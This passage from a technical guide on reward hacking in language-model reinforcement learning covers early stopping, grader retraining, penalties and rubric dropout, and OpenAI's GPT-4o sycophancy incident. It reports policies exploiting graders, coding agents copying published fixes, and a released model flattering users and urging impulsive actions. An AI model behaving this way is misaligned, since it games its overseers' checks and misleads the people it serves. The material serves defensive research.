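The team needs a trusted measure that it never uses as a reward, such as a panel's score on held-out prompts. It also chooses an evaluation interval of $m$ steps and a patience $k$, the number of consecutive disappointing evaluations it will accept.

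1. Score the starting policy and record it as the best checkpoint so far.
2. Every $m$ steps, save a checkpoint and score its answers to the same held-out prompts.
3. If the score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, record the new checkpoint as the best and reset the count of failures to zero. Otherwise, add one to the count.
4. When the count reaches $k$, stop the run and return to the best checkpoint.

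Mahmoud and colleagues report HealthBench scores every 50 steps for their two medical runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the score was 0.2925 at step 200, 0.2907 at step 250 and 0.2820 at step 300. With a patience of two and no margin, the rule would stop this run at step 300 and return to step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B, the highest score was 0.3190 at step 350, followed by 0.3134 at step 400 and 0.3159 at step 450, so the rule would stop at step 450 and return to step 350.

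A shorter patience saves training steps but stops more good runs by accident. Suppose the true score rises by 0.01 between evaluations, and the measured change has a standard error of 0.011, which is plausible for 300 shared prompts. The next evaluation would then fall below the current one 19% of the time, but the next two would both fall below it about 2% of the time.

### Why the training reward gives no signal

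Training keeps raising the score it optimizes, even after quality has begun to fall. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with a choice between three answers, of which only the first has any value. The reward model's training data compare the first answer with the third only once, and labels are noisy enough that the third wins 27% of the time. When the third wins, a reward model fitted fully to the data scores it infinitely higher than the first, and training ends on a worthless answer.

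The table applies their formula to milder, invented numbers. The starting policy gives a good answer 30% of the time, a worthless one 69% of the time, and an overrated one 1% of the time. Only the good answer has any true value. The training grader scores the three answers 1, 0 and 1.5, and an audit grader with half the error scores them 1, 0 and 0.75. Training strength is $1/\beta$, the inverse of the KL penalty weight.

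| Training strength | Share of overrated answers | Training grader's score | Audit grader's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 24% | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

True quality peaks near a strength of 3, while the training grader's score keeps climbing toward 1.5. The audit grader shares part of the training grader's bias, so its score doesn't peak until a strength of about 4.5, and a team that relied on it would stop too late.

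Real runs show the same pattern. In the four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's score peaked at or near the end. The table compares other measures for policies of three sizes, all trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The self-internalization gap is the signal computed from the policy's own probabilities.

| Policy size | Last checkpoint | Panel's score peaks | Self-internalization gap peaks |
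|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 450 | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 400 | 325 |

For the largest policy, the panel's score was highest at the end of training, so a team relying on the gap would have picked a checkpoint 75 steps too early.

The smallest policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain since the start of training, but the scores they list give 19%.

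Choosing the wrong checkpoint reduced the panel's reward only modestly. Across the three policy sizes, choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13% of that reward, and choosing by the training grader's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the smallest policy's panel score fell from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.360 at step 450, a loss of 1.9 points or 5% of the peak. Yet judges without the rubric rated the final policy well below the untrained model, and a stopping rule can't respond to damage that its measure doesn't detect.

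### Stopping when the reward is known to be wrong

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true quality during the run. The rule applies to tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. The paper describes a policy by a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.

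The true reward and the grader's reward each correspond to a direction in the space of possible policies, and the angle $\theta$ between them measures how wrong the grader is. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, a step directly along the grader's direction also raises the true reward.

Training can't follow that direction forever, because a policy can't take an action less than 0% of the time. When training reaches such a limit, it turns to the best direction still available, which gains less reward per unit of distance. After enough turns, the new direction may lower the true reward.

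If training is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the grader's direction, the true reward could lie up to $\theta$ further away. It is certain to keep rising only while $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90°, or equivalently while $\cos\varphi$ exceeds $\sin\theta$. The rule therefore stops at the first checkpoint $i$ where

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,G$$

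$J$ is the average reward from the training grader, $\eta_i$ is the list of numbers for policy $\pi_i$, and $G$ is the steepest possible gain per unit of distance. Training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 17% of $G$ for an angle of 10°, 50% for 30°, and 87% for 60°.

If the true reward is within $\theta$ of the grader's, it cannot fall before the stopping point. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout the run, the chosen checkpoint also has the highest worst-case true reward of any checkpoint in the run. If the gain doesn't shrink steadily, or the team sets $\theta$ too high, the rule may stop the run too early but still prevents a decline in true reward. If the team sets $\theta$ too low, the guarantee fails and the outcome can be as bad as with no early stopping.

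Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent had to cross. Training on the wrong reward eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of them. Their early-stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In randomly generated environments, the average loss was about 10%, although half the tests lost almost nothing. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could supply the rule with the exact angle between it and the training reward.

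A team training a language model can't apply the rule directly. The list would need an entry for every possible next token after every possible text, and the bound on $\theta$ would have to hold for every policy that training might reach. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, but a team that can collect enough judgments during a run can use them directly to decide when to stop. The theory supports a weaker warning sign. When the training grader's score rises less and less for the same amount of change in the policy, further gains in the score are more likely to come with a loss of quality.

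### The best score is partly luck

A measured score is the true score plus sampling error, so choosing the highest of many scores favors checkpoints with positive error. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.25 across answers' scores, the standard error is 0.014, so the best score will be too high by about 0.027 on average. From step 150 on, all the panel scores listed for the medical run with GPT-4o-mini lie within a range of 0.022.

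Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the inflation, because their difficulty affects every score alike. If scores on the same prompts have a correlation of $\rho$ between checkpoints, the inflation is about

$$1.87 \times \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of prompts. With a correlation of 0.7, it drops from 0.027 to 0.015. The error that all checkpoints share remains in the reported score, but it is as likely to be negative as positive.

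Chance variation in scores can also prolong a run. Mahmoud and colleagues place the panel's peak in that medical run at step 250, but in their list of scores for every 50th step, step 350 scores higher, at 0.3792 against 0.3789. With a patience of two and no margin, this difference of 0.0003 would reset the count and extend the run from step 350 to step 450. With a margin of 0.005, the rule would stop the run at step 350 and return to step 250. When scores are this close, the earlier checkpoint is the better choice because the policy has had less time to learn the grader's errors.

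To report an honest final score, a team needs a test set that it didn't use to choose the checkpoint. It can set aside another 300 prompts before training, leave them unscored until it has chosen a checkpoint, and then score only that checkpoint and the starting policy. If a disappointing result leads the team to pick another checkpoint, it has used the test set for selection and needs a new one. New prompts don't remove the audit grader's own bias, so people or a different grader should score at least some of the answers.

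### Reusing the audit set

Teams usually use audit scores for more than one decision. They may also use them to change the learning rate, revise the grader's prompt or decide where to resume a run. Each decision selects for whatever happens to do well on those 300 prompts.

A team that runs five rounds with 20 checkpoints each compares 100 candidates. If all 100 are equally good, the top one will score about 2.5 standard errors too high. The inflation can be larger when each round starts from the checkpoint that scored highest by luck in the previous round. Five successive choices among 20 checkpoints have 3.2 million possible outcomes, and for $N$ possible outcomes the expected inflation can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, which is 5.5 here. The real figure would be much lower because successive checkpoints resemble each other, but the team can't determine it from the audit set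 alone.

Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by their audit scores also selects for the audit grader's biases. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that flatter the user, the most flattering checkpoint may score highest. Choosing among 20 checkpoints selects for these biases far less strongly than training on thousands of scored answers, but the effect builds up over several rounds.

As a precaution, a team can divide 900 prompts into three sets. It uses one for routine checks, scores another only to confirm a decision to stop or return to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps the last for the final test. If scores on the routine set become higher than those on the confirmation set, the team's decisions have begun to overfit to the routine prompts.

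### What the best checkpoint already contains

Early stopping works best when the policy learns the task before it learns to exploit the grader. If it learns both at once, no checkpoint has the skill without the bias. This is a risk when the exploited feature tends to accompany good answers. In two of Wang and colleagues' HealthBench runs, exploitation began before step 100. If quality in such a run peaked at step 200, the best checkpoint would already exploit the grader.

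Going back further would remove the habit but also much of the improvement. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, 40% of the eventual gain in the panel's score had come by step 50 and 64% by step 100. A team that returned to step 50 to avoid an early bias would therefore lose more than half of that gain. Before accepting a checkpoint, the team should count suspicious features in the checkpoint's answers and compare the counts with those for the starting model.

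### Stopping for good, or repairing the grader and resuming

Ending the run permanently is the simplest response, and it makes sense when the policy has little room left to improve. The policy in the medical run had much room left, since its ordinary answers never earned half the panel score of the answers it wrote when it could see the rubric. Stopping also leaves the grader's error in place for the next run.

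The alternative to early stopping is to return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the grader and resume. Without the repair, the policy would probably learn the same exploit again. The checkpoint should come from before the exploit began to spread, even if a later one has a higher score, because a policy that has already learned the exploit can keep using it after the repair.

The team also has to restore the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Optimizers usually keep a running average of recent gradients. With the settings Mahmoud and colleagues used, this average covers roughly the last ten steps. If the team restored the weights but kept the later average, the first few updates would still push the policy toward the exploit.

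The loss of computing time is often acceptable. Each of these runs took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or roughly 1.2 GPU-hours per step. Returning from step 300 to step 200 would discard about 120 GPU-hours, and returning from step 300 to step 50 would discard about 300 GPU-hours.

Deng and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers identify exploitation, intervene and watch for new exploits. They note that review and repair can remain a bottleneck after detection. Their simulator helps a team decide what to change before resuming training by predicting which orderings of the training problems carry less risk and which prompts contribute most to exploitation. In real runs that followed these predictions, exploitation began later and the policies did better at the task without relying on exploits.

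Karwowski and colleagues also propose a version that needs no rollback. When the true reward might start to fall, according to their rule, the team pauses training, obtains a more accurate reward with a smaller bound on $\theta$, and continues from the same policy. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided the bounds are valid and shrink toward zero. A team that discovers exploitation only after it has spread must return to an earlier checkpoint before using this approach.

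Developers sometimes need to go back further than the start of reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair software but instead found the published fix and built their patch from it. The developers noticed this in early experiments, turned the cases into training examples, and added them to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. They report that this improved the model's alignment. They also audited the later training and screened its tasks for loopholes, finding many that they had not seen during training. Changing mid-training means repeating every stage after it, so it takes far more training than a rollback, but it can make an exploit rarer before the grader can reward it.

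## Updating or retraining the grader during the run

A team that goes back to an earlier checkpoint still has to repair the grader before resuming training. It can retrain a reward model on new labels, add criteria for the exploits it has seen, or vary which criteria count at each step.

### Why a fixed grader becomes less accurate

A grader's error rate depends on the outputs it scores. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the mathematics grader that accepted empty openers was wrong on 2.1% of ordinary answers and 61% of openers. If one answer in 1,000 is an opener, this grader errs on about 2.2% of all answers, and if half are openers, it errs on about 32%. Training can therefore raise the error rate of an unchanged grader by moving the policy toward outputs that it grades badly.

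Trained reward models have the same problem. They learn from answers that the starting policy wrote, but later in the run they score answers unlike any in their training data. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness of rubrics. The same criteria apply at every step, and many are general ones, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, so training reinforces the shortcut on many prompts at once.

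### Retraining a reward model on new outputs

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A labeler marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The team combines the new labels with those from earlier rounds.
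4. It trains a new reward model on the combined labels, always from the same initial model.
5. It trains the policy against the new reward model.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the human labeler. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the trained reward models had 70 million. Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO, and Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, in most cases with eight random seeds. They compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

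| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels so far | All labels so far worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Policy at the start of a round | Last round's policy; a blend of its weights with earlier ones; the model before reinforcement learning | The model before reinforcement learning was most reliable |

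Retraining helped under every option for combining labels. In the first round, the labeler's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at that distance. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth, whichever options were used. The average scores of the reward model and the labeler moved closer together, but their score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point.

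Training each reward model on all the labels takes more compute as the run goes on, since the fourth round has four times as much data as the first. If humans did the labeling, the labels would probably cost more than the training. If a person needs five minutes to compare two answers, 1,000 pairs take about 83 hours per round. Combining reward models helped more when they had 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked almost as well as training on all the labels.

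Restarting each round from the original model discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, so after four rounds and 24,000 steps, the final policy has had only 6,000 steps of training. But continuing from the last policy did worse. Those policies exploited the reward model again in the second round and had lost so much variety that their average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst exploitation didn't recover.

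Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had less success with retraining. Their reward model scored replies in counseling conversations and was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. They retrained it with about 15,000 additional pairs that targeted the habits a policy had learned from it. A new policy trained on the retrained model exploited it too, mostly through different habits. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on the usual test set, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so their accuracy did not show which habits each one rewarded.

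The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the labeler's preferences were correct by definition. Baldo and colleagues built their pairs automatically, requiring the preferred answer to show none of the listed habits and to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If the old model also favored a habit that wasn't on the list, the preferred answers would tend to show it, and the new model would learn to favor it too.

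### Adding penalties for exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties that change during training. Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the latest 512 answers, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives their reward scores, whether each answer's advantage was positive or negative, and the penalties already in force. It looks for habits that make answers worse but raise the reward model's score, and describes each one so that a judge can recognize it in a single answer. Dynalize adds at most one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears in at least two groups and no existing penalty covers it.

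A smaller model then checks every training answer against all active penalties. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.4 but shows two of the habits gets 0.4, so it ranks below a plain answer that scores 0.9. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the answers in a step triggers it.

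With a sample of only 32 answers, the method can miss a habit while it is still rare. If 10% of answers show the habit, independently of the prompt, it has about an 84% chance of appearing in at least two of the 16 groups. That chance falls to 47% if 5% of answers show it, and to 13% if 2% do. The language model also has to recognize the habit. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only respond to exploitation already visible in the outputs.

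They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on counseling and on short stories. Counseling benchmark scores run from 1 to 6, and story scores from 0 to 100:

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
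| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the reward model's score and raised the benchmark scores, as expected if part of the reward came from bad habits. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so its judgments could have favored the policy that avoided the habits it penalized. However, two other models rated the same counseling conversations, and that policy's late advantage was at least as large in their ratings as in GLM 5.2's.

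Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it rose the same way until one penalty explicitly covered the habit. At the end of the story run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

Dynalize accepted its first counseling penalty at step 5 and its twentieth at step 187, so it was still detecting new habits near the end. Five of the 20 penalties concern explanations the patient hadn't asked for. Dynalize added these at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, with slightly different descriptions. The policy may have moved to forms of explanation that the earlier penalties didn't cover, or the duplicate check may have failed to reject repeated penalties for the same habit. If the penalties were duplicates, a single unrequested explanation could lower the score by up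 to 2.5 points.

Dropping a penalty too soon can let a habit return. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, removed, and had to be restored at step 45. A team can avoid this by continuing to count habits in a sample of answers after dropping the penalties for them.

### Writing new rubric criteria from the policy's answers

Rubric-based runs can use new criteria in the same way. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare eight pairs of answers to each prompt at every step. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control model, which is either the starting policy or the policy one step earlier. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. About eight criteria remain, and these are added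 to the original rubric for that update.

Rezaei and colleagues give a bound that explains why missing criteria matter:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le \lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\right]}$$

The left side is the distance between the gradient from a complete rubric and the gradient from the current one. On the right, $\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Finding criteria that carry half of the missing weight halves the bound. This assumes that the grader judges each criterion correctly and that every new criterion belongs in the rubric, since a mistaken criterion adds its own error.

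The added criteria improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's results by up to 8% over the original human-written rubrics alone. The researchers' own evaluation sets used fixed rubrics without the added criteria, so those gains didn't come from scoring the policy on criteria written during its training.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Each question had a rubric with a permanent set of criteria based on search results. During training, GPT-4.1 read all the answers in a group and added positive criteria for useful things the rubric missed and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but this gain reflects the training as a whole and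 doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the rubric.

To limit cost, Shao and colleagues keep only the added criteria on which the answers' scores vary most. This removes a criterion that penalizes copying text both when no answer copies and when every answer does. Removing it doesn't affect the current update, because a penalty applied to every answer cancels out, but the criterion may be missing later when the answers differ again.

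Yang and colleagues also found some evidence against giving extra weight to criteria whose verdicts vary. They tested POW3R, a method that does this, on medical prompts. Late in training, a stronger grader scored the POW3R policy at 27.0% and a policy trained on the unchanged rubric at 28.2%. They suspect that verdicts vary most on the criteria the policy is currently learning to exploit. The result may not apply to Shao and colleagues' method, because POW3R reweights a fixed rubric while theirs keeps adding new criteria.

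### Blocking one exploit can leave room for the next

If a grader has several weaknesses, fixing one may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their runs with the same starting policy, grader and random seed, but with an added rule that rejected one of the planted patterns.

In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than it had originally. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most often, which was not the one the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited the same pattern as before.

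Exposure, the rate at which a pattern earns rewards at the start, helps explain the short delays. By the formula fitted to the main runs, a pattern with an exposure of 4 reaches onset at about step 70 and one with an exposure of 3.5 at about step 80, so blocking the first pattern delays onset by about 10 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern didn't spread because the grader accepted it on 30% of problems, barely more often than it accepted the policy's answers overall (26%).

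The policy probably replaced one exploit with another more easily in these runs than it usually would, because the planted patterns together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data and an alternative was always available. But Baldo and colleagues planted nothing, and their policy also found mostly different habits after they retrained the reward model. A team that finds one exploit should list the other patterns its grader accepts and fix those with high exposure in the same refresh.

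### Varying which criteria count

Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to identify an exploit. At every training step, it leaves a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

$s_k$ is 1 if the grader judges criterion $k$ met, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. All answers to the same prompt use the same selection of criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics. The grader still judges every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra calls.

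Suppose two answers each score 6 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 6 points and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep an average lead of 3 points. But the first answer's lead is 6 points half the time and zero otherwise, while the second's usually stays within about 1.2 points of 3. Dropout therefore adds more noise to the reward for an exploit that satisfies one valuable criterion than to the reward for an answer that satisfies several smaller ones. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. The exploit is still rewarded on average, so by this reasoning dropout should slow exploitation but not prevent it.

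They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to separate benchmark prompts every 20 steps. The table gives its average score over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Prompts and policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
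| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points on medical prompts and 7 on science prompts. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, a rate of 60% scored half a point below training without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

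Quality still declined with dropout, but by less. Without dropout, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak on science prompts, compared with 16.4 points at a dropout rate of 50%. The peak without dropout was 67.5%, about 10 points above the best dropout run's average late in training, so stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Teams can combine the two methods, and dropout reduces the loss if they stop too late. These results come from one run per setting.

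Some rubrics state the same requirement in several criteria. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raised the stronger grader's scores further at every policy size. Neither method can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### What can go wrong in a refresh

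Retraining can teach the new grader to repeat the old grader's errors if the old grader, or another model with the same bias, labels the new outputs. People, or an audit grader whose errors differ from the training grader's, should label at least part of the data without seeing the old scores.

Scores from two grader versions may also not be comparable. Reward models usually learn only which of two answers is better, so adding 2 points to every score would leave their preferences unchanged. A retrained model can therefore give much higher or lower scores to the same answers. Rubric scores also shift when the criteria change. An answer that earns 14 of 20 points scores 0.70, but if the team adds a 5-point criterion that it doesn't meet, the same answer scores 0.56. A team that plots scores from both versions on one curve could mistake the drop for a decline in quality. The team also has to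 remeasure the baseline for the score gap and reset any alarm that uses it.

A new grader that only stops rewarding a habit such as self-praise may leave it in place. A penalty reduces the habit, but only through groups where some answers contain it and others don't. About 98% of groups of eight are mixed when 60% of answers contain the habit, but only about 8% are mixed when 99% do. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run, the most common habits became much rarer after they were penalized, but persisted at low rates to the end.

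### Comparing grader versions on frozen outputs

A team can separate a change in the grader from a change in the policy by having both versions score the same stored outputs:

1. Before training, save 200 answers from the starting policy. During the run, add 200 from a recent checkpoint, 100 known exploits, and 100 good answers that resemble exploits, such as long answers that need their length. Don't train any grader on these outputs.
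2. Give each grader version a number, and record its model, prompt, rubric, sampling settings and scoring formula.
3. Score all 600 outputs with the old and new versions. Score them twice with the old one to see how much its scores vary by chance.
4. Have people read the outputs on which the versions disagree most, without telling them which version gave which score.
5. Accept the new version only if it scores the exploits lower and leaves the good answers' scores roughly unchanged.
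6. Record the step at which the new version takes over, and rescore the saved audit answers from earlier checkpoints so that the whole curve uses one version.

Suppose the average scores are as follows:

| Stored outputs | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Policy at step 200 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Known exploits | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Good answers that resemble exploits | 0.75 | 0.73 |

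The reward would drop by 0.19 when the new grader replaced the old one at step 200, even if the policy stayed the same. Since the start of training, the policy's score had risen by 0.29 under the old grader but only 0.14 under the new one, so about half of the apparent progress was credit that the new grader no longer gives. If the value in the last row had fallen to 0.50, the new grader would be lowering the scores of good answers because of their form, and the team should reject it.

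The test in step 5 resembles one in *Rubric Armor* (Haocheng Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which repairs rubrics before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and another revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. Across nine test sets, the resulting rubrics favored the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. A team can use such attacks to find exploits before the policy does and add them to its frozen set.

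Rescoring 600 outputs takes 1,800 grader calls, including the repeat. The frozen set also becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the team should add a new set of outputs at each refresh and keep the earlier sets unchanged.

### When to refresh and when to restart

If a team finds the exploit while most answers still lack it, the team can update the grader and continue from the current policy. Most groups then contain some answers with the exploit and some without, so a penalty works at once. The team can track the share of answers that use the exploit for about the next 20 steps, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if that share isn't clearly falling.

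If nearly every answer contains the exploit, or the answers have lost most of their variety, it is better to return to an earlier checkpoint before training with the new grader. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a better reward model can't easily fix such a policy. If even the earliest checkpoints produce the exploit, or if the new grader scores most of what the policy has learned differently from the old one, the team should restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

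The team can add or adjust penalties and criteria every few steps, because the rest of the reward stays the same. Retraining a reward model requires many new labels and may shift every score, so it is better done between runs or at a planned pause. After either kind of update, the team should keep checking frequently, because another exploit can follow within 10 or 20 steps.

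## Two cases in which a reward bias reached released models

Most measurements of grader exploitation come from experiments on small policies. OpenAI has also published accounts of two cases in which a biased reward changed models in public use. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and from late 2025 several models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. Both times, people noticed something odd before anyone traced it to a reward.

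### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company updates ChatGPT's models by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals with different weights score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and also included changes involving memory and newer data.

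OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). The new signal probably added to the sycophancy, because users' votes can favor agreeable answers.

Two changes that are harmless separately can combine to do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If votes make up a quarter of the reward, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. Suppose another change raises the flattering answer's primary score to 0.7. Without the votes, the frank answer would still score higher, 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.725, even though testing each change separately would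 have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Votes, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |

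None of OpenAI's release evaluations for the GPT-4o update tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they hadn't explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. With only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding back the update, OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

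The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattering model had been reaching users for about four days when the rollback began. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them used the updated model. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, at a time when many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

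### What could have caught the flattery

OpenAI hasn't published data from the training run, so we can only infer which safeguard would have worked. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because its measures, like the new reward, came from users. If users' votes favored flattery during training, they would probably favor it in the trial too. An audit grader that shares the training grader's bias fails in the same way.

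The earliest sign might have come from plotting each reward signal separately during the run. In the invented example with both changes, suppose flattering answers grow from 10% to 50% of the total. The average score from votes rises by 0.16 while the primary score falls by 0.04. The combined reward rises by only 0.01, so plotting it alone wouldn't show the problem. Training already computes these scores, so comparing them would have taken almost no extra work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did.

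A direct test would have measured how much the model's answer depends on what the user wants to hear. A team can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion, for example about a risky investment, and count how often the model's advice changes to match. It can run the pairs on the previous release and on each checkpoint of the combined run. With 300 pairs, a rise in that rate from 10% to 20% would be about 3.5 standard errors. Testing each change separately wouldn't have been enough if the shift came from their combination.

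The expert testers noticed something odd at the last step before release. Someone then needed to identify the odd feature and count how often it appeared in answers from the old and new models. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

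### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful bias that lasted longer. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

| When | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
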